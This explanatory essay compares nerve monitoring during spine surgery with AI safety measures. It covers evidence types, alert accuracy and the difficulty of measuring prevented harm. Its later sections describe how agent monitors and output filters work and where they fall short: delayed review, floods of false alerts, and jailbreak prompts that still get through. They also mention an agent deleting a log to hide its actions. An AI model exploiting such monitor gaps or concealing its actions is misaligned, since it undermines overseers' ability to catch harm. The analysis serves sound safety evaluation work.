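# Randomised Trials and Expert Consensus as Evidence for Safety Measures: Surgical Nerve Monitoring and AI

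## Nerve monitoring in surgery and safety measures in AI

Intraoperative neurophysiological monitoring (IONM) is the recording of nerve and spinal cord signals during surgery, so that the team learns of an injury while it may still be reversible. It entered scoliosis surgery in the 1970s and is now common in operations that straighten a curved spine, remove a tumour from the spinal canal or fix screws into the vertebrae. Specialists still disagree about the evidence for it. Some want randomised trials, in which chance decides which patients get monitoring. Others hold that accurate alerts, a plausible mechanism and expert agreement are enough. AI companies and the officials who oversee them face a similar question about measures meant to prevent failures that are rare and hard to reproduce in a test.

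### Three alerts in one operation

*Beyond Neuromonitoring* (Grabala, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) describes a 15-year-old girl with severe scoliosis, a sideways curve of the spine. Her curve measured 90 degrees at chest level, and scans showed her spinal cord flattened against the bone on the inside of it. The surgeons planned to put screws into the vertebrae from her upper back to her lower back, fix two metal rods to the screws, and use the rods to pull the spine straighter. Once she was asleep and face down, the monitoring team recorded baseline signals travelling up the cord to the brain and down from the brain to the muscles. Both were stable and equal on the two sides.

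The first alert came when the surgeons seated the right rod and the signals on her right side vanished. They removed the rod at once and the signals returned immediately. Her blood pressure and heart rate had not changed. The surgeons flattened the bend in the rods a little and tried again. The left rod went in without trouble, but the signals disappeared on both sides when they seated the right one. The signals did not return immediately after the surgeons removed both rods, so the team raised her blood pressure to increase blood flow through the spinal cord. After about 15 minutes, the signals were back at baseline.

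On the third attempt, the left rod alone caused the signals to fail on both sides, and this time her blood pressure fell to 60/50 and her heart slowed. The surgeons removed the rod and attempted no correction for about 45 minutes while the anaesthetists worked on her circulation. A scan in the operating room showed no misplaced screw. When the signals had recovered to half of baseline, the surgeons resumed the correction more gently and completed it. By the end, the signals were close to baseline. She had no new loss of movement or feeling after the operation or at six months, though by then she reported uneven sweating and a difference in temperature between her legs.

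The case cannot show that monitoring saved her from paralysis. In the later episodes the team removed metal, raised the blood pressure and waited, all at about the same time, and Grabala and colleagues decline to credit any one of these steps. The first episode is easier to interpret because the rod was the only thing that obviously changed. Even then, the team saw only a signal return. Nobody knows whether she would have woken unable to walk if the surgeons had worked without a monitor and left that first rod in place.

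### What each method records

Somatosensory evoked potentials (SSEPs) test the pathway for sensation. An electrode stimulates a nerve at the wrist or ankle, and electrodes on the scalp pick up the brain's response. The response is much smaller than the brain's background activity, so the equipment has to average many repetitions. *The Use of Intraoperative Neurophysiological Monitoring in Spine Surgery* (Charalampidis, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) puts the resulting delay at up to 16 minutes. The usual threshold for an alert is a response that shrinks by more than half or arrives more than 10% later than at baseline. SSEP monitoring runs throughout the operation, but it does not test the pathway for movement.

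Motor evoked potentials (MEPs) travel in the opposite direction, from brain to muscle. A short train of electrical pulses through the scalp excites the part of the brain that controls movement, and electrodes in the limb muscles record the response, which is large enough to read without averaging. However, the team gets a reading only when it delivers a stimulus. Djan, Galić and colleagues (2026), in *Reversible Causes of Transitory Motor Evoked Potential Decrease During Posterior Spine Fusion*, describe checks every five to seven minutes while the surgeons placed screws and every two to three minutes during the correction. Muscle relaxants and inhaled anaesthetics also weaken or abolish MEPs, so the anaesthetist has to use intravenous drugs. *Intraoperative Neurophysiological Monitoring in Spine Surgery* (2026) gives alarm thresholds for MEPs ranging from a 50% to an 80% loss of amplitude,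 and acknowledges that no alarm criteria are universally accepted across methods and procedures.

Electromyography (EMG) records electrical activity in the muscles and serves mainly to protect single nerve roots, the branches that leave the spinal cord between the vertebrae. A muscle stays electrically silent while its root is undisturbed, but pulling or heating the root produces bursts of activity. In triggered EMG, the surgeon passes a current through a newly placed screw. Intact bone insulates the nerve, so if a small current makes a muscle fire, the screw has probably broken through the bone beside it. Djan and colleagues used a threshold of 8 milliamperes. Charalampidis and colleagues report that both forms of EMG produce many false alarms.

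Teams therefore combine methods, and the methods can disagree. In a case that Djan and colleagues report, a 13-year-old girl lost the MEPs in both legs just after the surgeons placed screws in the middle of her back, while her SSEPs stayed normal. The team confirmed the position of the screws, replaced every electrode and stopped the drug that was holding her blood pressure down, but still had no MEPs in the legs. They woke her on the operating table, which took twenty minutes, and she was able to move her feet when asked. They put her back to sleep and finished the operation, and she had no motor deficit afterwards. The alert may have been false, or it may have marked a brief and harmless disturbance of the cord's blood supply, as the team guesses without measurements to confirm it.

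Monitoring can also miss an injury. *Risk Factors for Spinal Cord Monitoring Alerts in Paediatric Patients* covers 208 operations without an alert, and after one of them the patient had a dropped right foot. The baseline signals from that patient's right leg were poorly formed, so the team had little signal in which to detect a decline.

### What a team can do after an alert

An alert protects the patient only if someone acts on it. Hejrati, Srikandarajah and colleagues (2024), in *The Management of Intraoperative Spinal Cord Injury*, collected 16 published checklists and algorithms for responding to an alert. The anaesthetist checks the depth of anaesthesia, temperature, oxygen supply, blood count and, above all, blood pressure. All 16 recommend improving blood pressure if poor blood flow to the cord is the suspected cause, but nine set the target for mean arterial pressure at 80 mmHg or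 higher, two accept 70, and five give no figure. The monitoring technician looks for loose electrodes and electrical interference and repeats the test.

The surgeon first stops and considers undoing whatever came just before the alert. This may involve loosening or removing a rod, repositioning a screw, or looking for a blood clot pressing on the cord. Undoing a step is not always safe, because the spine may be unstable if the surgeon has already cut through a vertebra. In that case, some of the checklists advise inserting a temporary rod. If nothing works, the team can wake the patient or end the operation for the day. *Risk Factors for Spinal Cord Monitoring Alerts in Paediatric Patients* reports a case in which the team stopped a correction after losing signals twice and completed it two weeks later, with no new deficit.

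Hejrati and colleagues found very little research comparing different responses to alerts. Grabala and colleagues cite a series by Bozorgmehr and colleagues of 5,317 spinal operations in children, with alerts in 223. Signals recovered during surgery in 156 of those patients. The teams took 348 corrective actions for 237 alerts, about 1.5 per alert. Responses are hard to compare because surgeons can seldom attribute a recovery to a single action.

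### Kinds of evidence

A randomised trial assigns a measure by chance, so any other differences between the groups are also due to chance. Grabala and colleagues cite a trial of tranexamic acid, a drug that limits bleeding, in 111 patients having scoliosis surgery. Six patients who received a placebo needed donated blood, and none who received the drug did.

An observational study compares outcomes without controlling who received the measure. Correa, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Intraoperative neurophysiological monitoring versus no monitoring in intradural extramedullary tumor surgery*, pooled four such studies, covering 602 patients with tumours inside the membrane around the spinal cord but outside the cord itself. The odds of a new deficit with monitoring were 0.39 times the odds without it, but the association lost statistical significance when they left out either of two studies.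 Surgeons had also chosen whom to monitor, and they tend to choose the riskier cases. This distortion, known as confounding by indication, can make a useful measure look harmful. *The Role of Intraoperative Neurophysiological Monitoring in Spinal Surgery* reports fewer injuries with monitoring in controlled cohorts but higher crude injury rates in large registries, where the difficulty of the surgery distorts the comparison.

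Expert consensus is agreement that specialists reach by a stated procedure. For *A Clinical Practice Guideline for Prevention, Diagnosis and Management* (Fehlings, Alvi and colleagues, 2024), a panel voted anonymously and counted a point as agreed when 80% of members supported it.

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a system for medical guidelines that rates the certainty of evidence, from high to very low, separately from the strength of the recommendation. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Reviewers then raise or lower the rating for reasons such as bias or inconsistent results. Fehlings and colleagues rated their evidence low but still strongly recommended monitoring high-risk patients, which GRADE permits. The system also leaves a good deal to judgement. Correa and colleagues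 started at low, recorded two reasons for marking the evidence down a level, and still reported low, although marking it down would have made it very low.

### The dispute over trials

Nerve monitoring is common in spine surgery. Charalampidis and colleagues discuss a Scoliosis Research Society database of more than 100,000 spinal procedures, in which surgeons used a combination of monitoring methods in 65% of cases. Yet by early December 2026, no randomised trial had shown that monitoring prevents paralysis in spine surgery. Rush University Medical Center's *NeuroVision vs Standard Neuromonitoring*, which was still recruiting in April 2026, is designed to assign 148 patients to one of two monitoring systems and count new nerve injuries. Because both groups get monitoring, the trial cannot show how monitoring compares with no monitoring.

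Specialists draw different conclusions from this. Rezapour, Derakhshani and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Efficacy of Intraoperative Neuromonitoring*, reviewed 48 systematic reviews across many kinds of surgery, judged the benefit uncertain and called for large randomised trials. Their search ended in February 2021, so their evidence is older than the publication date suggests. Such trials are possible in the neighbouring field of thyroid surgery, where the nerve at risk controls the vocal cords, as several of the reviews drew on randomised trials there. Charalampidis and colleagues also find the evidence of benefit weak, but they think prospective studies of what to do after an alert are highly unlikely, for ethical and legal reasons, and ask for large observational studies instead. Fehlings and colleagues made a recommendation based on the evidence they had.

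The dispute depends partly on which patients are being considered. The strong recommendation covers people at high risk, such as those with rigid spinal curves or tumours inside the cord. Fehlings and colleagues also report considerable disagreement over whether monitoring is worthwhile in routine operations, where injury is rare.

### Safety measures in AI

An AI safety measure is anything added to an AI system, or to the way people use it, to reduce harm. One example, safety training, changes the model itself. After a language model has learned to predict text, the developer trains it further on examples and ratings of good and bad answers so that it refuses requests such as how to make a poison. Another example is an output filter, a separate program, often a smaller model, that checks each answer before the user sees it and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

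Among AI safety measures, monitoring an agent's actions most closely resembles IONM. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, such as running commands on a computer or sending messages, with little supervision. The monitor, often another model, reads those steps as they happen and flags suspicious ones, such as an attempt to delete a log or copy a password. A person or a fixed rule then determines whether the agent is stopped.

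Nobody appears to have published a comparison of these measures with surgical monitoring, so the parallels below are an argument to be tested, not an established view.

| | Spine surgery | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | The person whose nerves the team monitors | The AI system at work, together with the people it could harm |
| Alert | A signal falls past a threshold and the monitoring team warns the surgeon | A filter or monitor flags an output or action |
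| Response | Remove the rod, raise the blood pressure, pause or stop | Block the output, halt the agent, call in a human reviewer |
| Deficit | New loss of movement or feeling after surgery | Harm that occurs despite the measure, such as deleted data or a dangerous instruction delivered |
| Guideline | A specialist panel's recommendation, with a GRADE rating | A developer's safety policy, a technical standard or a regulator's rule |

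The first row fits badly because in surgery the signal comes from the body that would be injured, whereas an AI system can seriously harm someone else without being harmed itself. The second row also fits imperfectly, because alert thresholds for evoked potentials are relative to a baseline taken from the same patient shortly before. A monitor on an agent often has no such baseline and has to compare each action with a general description of bad behaviour. Its situation is closer to that of the team whose patient had poor signals in the right leg from the start.

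Safety training hardly fits the table, because it raises no alerts whose accuracy could be measured. Its surgical counterpart is something like the flatter bend that the surgeons gave the rods before their second attempt, a change made in advance to make trouble less likely. To find out whether safety training works, researchers have to compare models that had it with models that did not.

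## Detecting harm versus preventing it

Diagnostic accuracy is how well alerts match actual injuries. It is expressed as sensitivity, the share of injured patients for whom there was an alert, and specificity, the share of uninjured patients for whom there was none. Preventive benefit is how much using a monitor reduces harm compared with not using one. To measure accuracy, researchers need only monitor patients and examine them after surgery. Benefit also depends on what would have happened to the same patients without a monitor, which nobody observes. Most research on nerve monitoring measures accuracy, and much of the disagreement between specialist societies is about how far measures of accuracy can substitute for measures of benefit.

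### What neurologists and neurosurgeons concluded

The American Academy of Neurology's *Intraoperative Spinal Monitoring with Somatosensory and Transcranial Electrical Motor Evoked Potentials* (2012) summarises for clinicians a guideline on whether changes in SSEP and MEP signals predict paralysis. The guideline panel found four Class I studies and eight Class II studies. In the Academy's scheme for diagnostic research, a Class I study follows a broad range of patients forward in time and uses an acceptable method to establish who was harmed. It does not need a comparison group without monitoring. In all twelve studies, every patient who developed new paralysis or weakness of the limbs had shown a signal change during surgery. In the Class I studies, 16% to 40% of the patients with signal changes developed such a deficit. The Academy gave its highest rating, Level A, to the advice that surgeons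 should be told of the increased risk when signals change.

Of the patients who had an alert, 16% to 40% still woke with a deficit. This is strong evidence that alerts predict deficits, but it is hard to use as evidence that monitoring prevents them. The other 60% to 84% woke without a deficit, either because the alert was false or because the team rescued them, and the studies provide no way to tell which.

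The American Academy of Neurology acknowledged that no study in humans had directly measured whether responding to an alert helps. In controlled experiments on animals, intervening after an alert had reduced permanent injury, and the Academy thought it reasonable to assume that the same might hold for people. It also thought that controlled studies of the question in humans would probably never happen. The Academy's leaflet for patients, *Monitoring the Spinal Cord During Surgery*, is less careful. It says "strong evidence" shows that monitoring may help prevent paralysis, and it cites the twelve studies in support. Those studies are strong evidence that a signal change means danger, but the evidence that responding to it prevents injury comes from the animal experiments.

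Neurosurgeons drew a narrower conclusion from much the same research. Their 2017 guideline, endorsed by the American Association of Neurological Surgeons and the Congress of Neurological Surgeons, is summarised in *Guidelines for the Use of Electrophysiological Monitoring for Surgery* (Shank, Hadley and colleagues, 2018). A search of fifty years of literature produced 82 articles. The guideline accepted monitoring as a reliable and valid way to assess the spinal cord during surgery, but did not recommend it as a way to improve outcomes. It found no evidence that the cost of monitoring was justified for preventing injury, and concluded that monitoring should not count as the standard of care. A surgeon who departs from the standard of care is legally exposed if a patient sues, and Shank and colleagues say that the guideline serves to protect practitioners from standards proposed by "vested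 organizations".

Shank and colleagues overstate their evidence when they write that monitoring has "no therapeutic relationship with neurological outcome". A lack of good studies showing a benefit does not establish that there is none. The AANS/CNS Joint Section's *Intraoperative Electrophysiological Monitoring* (2018), a position statement from the two societies' spine specialists, is more accurate. It reports Level I evidence that monitoring is a reliable diagnostic tool, but insufficient evidence of a therapeutic benefit. It still advises monitoring whenever the surgeon thinks the information valuable, for example in deformity correction or cord compression.

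The AANS/CNS Joint Section statement reports no published data suggesting that monitoring leads surgeons to alter or abandon a procedure. This appears in a list of possible drawbacks, along with longer anaesthesia and needle injuries to staff, so the specialists presumably meant it as reassurance. It is an odd reassurance, because monitoring that never changed an operation could not prevent injuries. Surgeons in the published cases do change course after an alert.

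The two professions largely agree about the human data. Both accept that alerts predict injury, and neither has a human study showing that acting on alerts prevents it. The neurologists infer prevention from animal experiments and a plausible mechanism, while the neurosurgeons leave the question open.

### How accurate the alerts are

The largest set of accuracy figures comes from AO Spine, an international association of spine surgeons. *Accuracy of Intraoperative Neuromonitoring in the Diagnosis of Intraoperative Neurological Decline* (Alvi, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) pooled 164 studies covering 99,937 patients. It included only studies that reported how many alerts were true and how many were false, and checked them against an examination after surgery.

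| Method | Studies | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSEPs | 52 | 67.5% | 96.8% |
| MEPs | 75 | 90.0% | 95.6% |
| EMG | 16 | 48.3% | 92.9% |
| Combined methods | 69 | 91.0% | 93.8% |

These figures come from the body of the review. Its abstract reports 163 studies and a lower sensitivity of 83.5% for the combined methods, with no explanation of the difference. The AO Spine guideline by Fehlings and colleagues uses the figures in the table.

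Alvi and colleagues rated the certainty of all four rows as low. Of the 164 studies, 148 were retrospective. Each study included few injured patients, so the estimates of sensitivity are imprecise, and the pattern of results for MEPs and for combined methods suggested that less favourable studies had gone unpublished. Accuracy also depends on the alert threshold. In the two SSEP studies that used a 25% fall in signal, sensitivity was 90% but specificity was 27%, so nearly three-quarters of the uninjured patients triggered an alert. At the usual threshold of 50%, sensitivity was about 72% and specificity was 97.5%.

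A newer review found similar averages for the operations in which monitoring is most common. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Intraoperative Neurophysiologic Monitoring in Spinal Deformity Surgery*, O’Reilly, Dunker and colleagues (2026) reported an average sensitivity of 90.1% and an average specificity of 95.4%. But they estimate that a comparable new study could find a sensitivity anywhere from 43% to 99%.

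None of these figures measures how often monitoring prevents injury, so anyone who needs that rate has to get it elsewhere. Fehlings and colleagues cite two economic models that assume one. The first considers a 50-year-old patient with a 5% risk of neurological injury, uses a sensitivity of 94.3%, and assumes that the team prevents 52.4% of the injuries that trigger an alert. Without monitoring, 50 of 1,000 such patients would be injured. With it, the team would be alerted to about 47 of those injuries and prevent about 25. In the second model, by Sala and colleagues, monitoring is worthwhile for young people with scoliosis if it costs less than $977 per operation, but the model assumes that monitoring prevents every injury. If it prevented half of them, the break-even price would fall by about half. Better data on the accuracy of monitoring would not show whether either assumed prevention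 rate is correct.

### A worked example

Accuracy and benefit are also hard to separate in the data, because surgeons act on the alerts. Suppose that in 10 of 1,000 operations an injury is impending, meaning that the patient will wake with a deficit unless someone intervenes. If the monitor has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95.6%, as in the pooled results for MEPs, it gives a true alert in 9 of the 10 dangerous operations and a false alert in about 44 of the 990 safe ones.

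Now suppose that the surgeons reverse 6 of the 9 injuries in time. Those 6 patients wake up well, as do the 44 with false alerts, so the two groups look the same after surgery. A study that scores each alert by the patient's final condition will record 3 true alerts (the injuries that the surgeons did not reverse in time), 1 missed injury and 50 false alerts. The calculated sensitivity will be 3 in 4, or 75%, although the monitor detected 9 of the 10 impending injuries, or 90%.

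The successful rescues are what lowered the figure. If *s* is the true sensitivity and *r* is the share of detected injuries that the surgeons reverse, the sensitivity scored on final outcomes is

*s*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *sr*).

With *s* at 90%, the recorded sensitivity is 90% when surgeons reverse none of the detected injuries, 75% when they reverse two-thirds and about 47% when they reverse nine-tenths. If they reverse all of them, the only patients left with a deficit are those whose injuries the monitor missed. The recorded sensitivity is then zero, and the monitor would look useless because the hospital responded so well to its alerts.

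A second hypothetical hospital also performs 1,000 operations, but only 4 injuries are impending. Its monitor gives an alert for 3 of them, misses 1, and gives 50 false alerts. The surgeons respond to every alert but prevent none of the injuries, and all 4 patients wake with a deficit.

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Impending injuries | 10 | 4 |
| Injuries reversed after an alert | 6 | 0 |
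| Recorded true alerts | 3 | 3 |
| Recorded missed injuries | 1 | 1 |
| Recorded false alerts | 50 | 50 |
| Operations with no alert and no deficit | 946 | 946 |

A study scored on final outcomes contains only the last four rows, which are identical for the two hospitals. Yet monitoring spared six people a deficit in the first hospital and nobody in the second. No statistical method can recover this difference from the counts, because they provide only three independent numbers (the fourth follows from the total of 1,000) and there are four unknowns: the number of impending injuries, the true sensitivity, the true specificity and the share of injuries reversed. Pooling a hundred such studies would make the counts more precise but would not resolve the ambiguity.

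The example favours monitoring by assuming that the 44 false alerts do no harm. A team that responds to a false alert may wake the patient, prolong the operation or settle for less correction of the spine. Fehlings and colleagues concede that false alerts can harm the course of an operation and that nobody has been able to quantify that harm. Net benefit would be the injuries reversed minus any harm the responses cause.

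### How to score an alert that goes away

When a signal falls and then recovers after the team intervenes, the patient is under anaesthetic and cannot be examined at either moment to find out whether an injury was under way. Skinner and Holdefer (2014), in *Intraoperative Neuromonitoring Alerts That Reverse With Intervention*, call this the treatment paradox. Researchers still have to classify these alerts, and they disagree about how to do it.

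Di Martino, Papalia and colleagues (2019), in *Should evoked potential monitoring be used in degenerative cervical spine surgery?*, counted every alert without a later deficit as false. In its 2024 position statement, *Intraoperative somatosensory evoked potential (SEP) monitoring*, the American Society of Neurophysiological Monitoring counts an alert as true if the team responded, the signal improved and the patient woke without a deficit. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Roles of multimodal intra-operative neurophysiological monitoring (IONM)*, classified such alerts as indeterminate. The definitions in *Importance of Intraoperative Neuromonitoring for Corrective Surgery* (2025) cover only signal losses that persist despite attempts to restore the signal, so an alert that reverses is neither true nor false.

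The choice matters a great deal. For the first hospital, it is realistic to assume that 30 of the 44 false alerts also cleared after the team acted. This can happen when a loose electrode or a passing effect of the anaesthetic causes the alert.

| Scoring rule | True alerts | Missed injuries | False alerts | Set aside | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What really happened | 9 | 1 | 44 | 0 | 90% | 95.6% |
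| Reversed alerts are false (Di Martino and colleagues) | 3 | 1 | 50 | 0 | 75% | 95.0% |
| Reversed alerts are true (the monitoring society) | 39 | 1 | 14 | 0 | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| Reversed alerts are indeterminate (Chen and colleagues) | 3 | 1 | 14 | 36 | 75% | 98.5% |

None of the three rules gives the right answer. The monitoring society's rule is the most favourable to monitoring, but it presupposes the point in dispute and gives a count of 36 rescues when there were 6. Classing every reversed alert as false is the opposite mistake and leaves out all 6.

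In real series, the classification of just as large a share of alerts depends on the scoring rule. In *Analysis of 5317 Consecutive Pediatric Spinal Deformity Intraoperative Neuromonitoring (IONM) Alerts* (Bozorgmehr, Rakers and colleagues, 2026), signals recovered during surgery in seven in ten of the children with alerts, and these are the alerts that different rules can count differently. Alvi and colleagues used each study's own counts of true and false alerts, so their pooled figures probably mix several rules.

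Skinner and Holdefer propose assessing reversed alerts one by one, using the guidelines that the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill drew up for judging whether an association is causal. They ask, for instance, whether the signal fell right after a step that could have injured the cord and recovered right after the surgeon undid it. The 15-year-old girl's first alert would score well because little but the rod had changed. Her third would score less well because her blood pressure collapsed at about the same time. When Skinner and Holdefer rescored three published studies this way, the alerts performed about as well as other diagnostic tests in medicine.

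That rule is better than any of the blanket ones, and it keeps information that they discard. But good timing shows only that the rod caused the signal to fall, not that leaving the rod in would have caused a deficit.

### Evaluating the whole chain

If the trouble comes from evaluating nerve monitoring as a diagnostic test, one solution is to evaluate it as a treatment. Howick and colleagues (2015) considered both approaches in *Foundations for evidence-based intraoperative neurophysiological monitoring*. They give three reasons for evaluating at least some uses of monitoring as a treatment, or as part of what they call an "interventional cascade".

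Their first reason is that practical barriers limit how well anyone can measure the accuracy of monitoring. The main barrier, shown in the worked example, is that measuring true sensitivity would require the team to watch signals fall and do nothing, which no surgeon will do. The second reason is that a blood test can be useful simply because it tells a patient what is wrong, whereas the monitoring team reports a signal change so that the surgeon will act during the operation. The third is that monitoring should improve outcomes when the response it prompts changes the course of surgery. Researchers can test this by checking whether patients do better only where alerts lead to effective action.

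Monitoring prevents an injury only if the monitor detects it, the alert comes while the injury is still reversible, the team acts on the alert, and the action works. The overall benefit is the product of the success rates at each step. In the first hospital, detection was 90% and the later steps together were 67%, so monitoring prevented 60% of the impending injuries. Accuracy still matters because it limits how many injuries monitoring can prevent. If EMG detects 48% of injuries, responding to its alerts cannot prevent more than 48%. Knowing a monitor's accuracy also helps to explain why outcomes have not improved. If the monitor detects nearly every injury, researchers can look for the fault in the response.

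The benefit of monitoring depends as much on how common impending injuries are as on any step in the chain. If 1 operation in 1,000 is heading for an injury, a monitor as accurate as the one in the example will give about one true alert and 44 false ones. Some studies of outcomes fit this. Alvi and colleagues cite a review of 720 patients by Traynelis and colleagues, who concluded that surgeons can safely relieve pressure in the neck without monitoring, and another by Ajiboye and colleagues, who found no advantage from monitoring in operations through the front of the neck. For a more dangerous kind of operation, Fehlings and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues of 196 patients in whom a spinal ligament had turned to bone. The odds of a spinal cord injury with monitoring were 0.14 times the odds without it. These are the right outcomes to study, but none of the three studies assigned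 monitoring at random.

Howick and colleagues accept that controlled trials of monitoring are hard to run. As a first step, they recommend a large observational study across many hospitals, whose results could justify controlled trials. O'Reilly and colleagues reached a similar view eleven years later. After pooling 38 studies as if monitoring were a diagnostic test, they advise readers to think of it as a monitoring system that depends on intervention.

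### Detection rates in AI

Developers usually test an AI monitor on planted failures. A researcher instructs an agent to do something harmful in a test environment, such as copying a password, and measures how often the monitor flags it, which is the monitor's sensitivity. The researcher also runs the monitor on ordinary work to measure the rate of false alerts, which gives its specificity.

These figures are in one way easier to interpret than those from surgery. Researchers plant the failures, so they know which runs contain one, and they can let each run play out without responding. The test therefore avoids the treatment paradox, and a detection rate of 90% means that the monitor flagged 90% of the planted failures. But researchers can only plant failures that somebody has thought of, and a monitor may do worse on failures that arise on their own.

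Even a perfectly measured detection rate doesn't show what happens after detection. Suppose that a monitor flags 90% of planted password thefts, but in use a person reviews the flags the next morning while the agents keep working. The passwords have been stolen by then, so the monitor has almost no benefit. SSEPs have a milder form of this problem because averaging the signals delays the warning. Stopping an agent in time may not be enough either. If someone halts an agent halfway through moving a database, the database may be in a worse state than before, much as a surgeon who has cut through a vertebra cannot undo the cut.

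The volume of actions makes the response harder still. If agents take a million actions and 10 of them are harmful, a monitor as accurate as the one in the surgical example will flag 9 of the 10, along with about 44,000 harmless actions. Reviewing the flags at a minute each would take more than 700 hours, and a reviewer who has dismissed thousands of false alerts may well dismiss the 9 true ones too. The same specificity is tolerable in an operating theatre, where a false alert occurs about once in 23 operations, but it is far too low for this many actions.

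Output filters are different because they block automatically, so detection and response are nearly the same event. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI developer Anthropic, reports a test using 10,000 machine-written prompts designed to trick one of the company's Claude models into giving dangerous information. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time without filters and 4.4% of the time with filters on both the user's questions and the model's answers. The filters raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

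Sharma and colleagues compared the same model with and without the filters, a comparison missing from most of the surgical literature. It shows that the filters clearly prevented dangerous answers in the test, rather than only detecting them. The percentages do not measure harm in the world, which depends on how many real users attempt such prompts, how many of those could and would act on an answer, and how many would find the same information elsewhere after a refusal. If hardly anyone could do damage, the filters resemble monitoring in a routine neck operation, accurate but with little to prevent. If a few people could, the 4.4% of attacks that still succeed may matter more than the roughly 95% of otherwise successful attacks that the filters stopped.

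The treatment paradox also arises when a developer deploys a monitor or filter. If a log shows 50 blocked actions, some of the blocks may have averted harm and the rest interrupted harmless work, as with the 50 recorded false alerts in the worked example. An agent that tries to delete a log file may be hiding something or clearing disk space. Unlike a surgeon, the developer can often copy the agent and its surroundings as they stood just before the block, switch off the monitor and let the copy continue in a sealed test environment. The copy may not do exactly what the original would have done, since these models vary from run to run, so the developer would need to repeat the test many times. The results would give an estimate of how many blocked actions would have led to harm, which the surgical studies cannot provide.

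## What a randomised comparison adds

The case for trials of nerve monitoring rests on four claims: monitored patients differ from unmonitored ones, statistical adjustment removes only recorded differences, practices that sounded sensible have disappointed when researchers tested them, and monitoring costs money and sometimes disrupts an operation needlessly. If all four hold, comparing the outcomes of patients whom surgeons chose to monitor with those of other patients is a poor way to find out whether monitoring prevents deficits.

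### Who gets monitored

*The Significance of Motor Evoked Potential Changes* covers 958 spinal operations at one institution, and surgeons used monitoring in 40% of them. The monitored patients more often had a tumour, an injury, a deformity or an existing deficit. Their median blood loss was 200 ml, compared with 50 ml for unmonitored patients. A comparison of raw outcomes would suffer from confounding by indication, because it would largely compare hard operations with easy ones.

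An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 patients are at high risk. Without monitoring, 10% of the high-risk patients and 1% of the others would wake with a deficit, and monitoring halves both rates. Surgeons monitor 80% of high-risk patients but only 10% of the others.

| Deficits | Monitored | Unmonitored |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons choose: high-risk patients | 80 of 1,600 | 40 of 400 |
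| Surgeons choose: other patients | 4 of 800 | 72 of 7,200 |
| Surgeons choose: everyone | 84 of 2,400 (3.5%) | 112 of 7,600 (1.5%) |
| Chance decides: everyone | 70 of 5,000 (1.4%) | 140 of 5,000 (2.8%) |

When surgeons choose whom to monitor, the monitored patients have more than twice the deficit rate of the unmonitored ones, even though monitoring halves every patient's risk. Random assignment puts about 1,000 high-risk patients in each group without anyone needing to know who they are, so the monitored group's deficit rate is about half that of the unmonitored group.

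Without randomisation, a study can understate or overstate the benefit of monitoring. If surgeons reserve monitoring for the hardest cases and those patients still do better, defenders of monitoring can argue that the true benefit must be larger than the study suggests. This reasoning holds if the groups differ only in difficulty, but a hospital that pays for monitoring may also have more experienced surgeons, which would make monitoring look more effective than it is. Comparing patients from different periods can have the same effect. In the study by Kim and colleagues of patients with an ossified spinal ligament, monitoring looked very effective, but the surgeons had operated on the unmonitored patients in an earlier period. Anything else the surgeons had improved in the meantime would look like a benefit of monitoring.

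The four tumour studies that Correa and colleagues pooled have the same weakness. They did not consistently adjust for tumour position, the patient's condition before surgery or the surgeon's experience, so Correa and colleagues had to pool raw counts. The absolute benefit looks large, at roughly one early deficit avoided for every 11 patients monitored, but nobody can say whether that estimate is too high or too low. Correa and colleagues call their findings "hypothesis-generating rather than confirmatory" and support selective use of monitoring until prospective studies report.

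### Matching patients on paper

Researchers usually try to correct such comparisons with propensity score matching. They estimate each patient's probability of being monitored from recorded characteristics, then compare monitored and unmonitored patients with similar probabilities. Cole, Veeravagu and colleagues did this in *Intraoperative neuromonitoring in single level spinal procedures*, using a national database of 85,640 patients who had surgery on one level of the spine between 2006 and 2010. About one in eight had monitoring. The table gives the rates of neurological complications after matching.

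| Operation | Monitored | Unmonitored |
|---|---|---|
| Disc removal and fusion through the front of the neck | 0.09% | 0.13% |
| Lumbar fusion | 0.32% | 0.58% |
| Lumbar laminectomy (removing bone to relieve pressure) | 0.0% | 1.18% |
| Lumbar discectomy (removing part of a disc) | 1.24% | 0.91% |

Only the difference for laminectomy was statistically significant. Monitoring could still have an effect in the other three operations, and a fall from 0.58% to 0.32% would be well worth having if it were real. Among discectomy patients, those who were monitored had slightly more complications, and 4.29% of them returned to hospital within 30 days, compared with 3.34% of unmonitored patients. Monitoring could conceivably have caused some of this, but it seems more likely that surgeons chose to monitor patients they were already worried about, for reasons that the database didn't record and matching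 therefore couldn't account for.

In *Does intraoperative neurophysiologic monitoring matter in noncomplex spine surgeries?*, Ney, van der Goes and Nuwer (2015) studied similar operations and reached the opposite conclusion. They used hospital discharge records that represent about 1.1 million simple fusions and decompressions in the United States. Complications followed 0.8% of monitored operations and 1.4% of unmonitored ones. After adjustment for age, other illnesses, type of operation and hospital features, the odds of a complication with monitoring were 0.60 times the odds without it.

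Ney and colleagues blame the difference on the matching, which discarded most of the unmonitored patients, ignored the year of surgery and split the rest into four small groups. These criticisms are fair, but their own records also have gaps. The billing codes do not show how severe a complication was, or whether the patient already had the problem on admission. The hospitals reported monitoring in only 4.9% of operations, so the "unmonitored" group probably includes many patients who had it. Ney and colleagues expect this to make the benefit look smaller, provided that the missing codes are unrelated to how patients fared.

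Later studies have not settled the matter. *The utility of intraoperative neuromonitoring* (2021) used the same national records for later years and found no significant effect in simple lumbar fusions. Chen, Plantz and colleagues (2026), in *Intraoperative Neuromonitoring in Transforaminal Lumbar Interbody Fusion Increases Costs*, matched patients in another national sample and also reported no protective effect.

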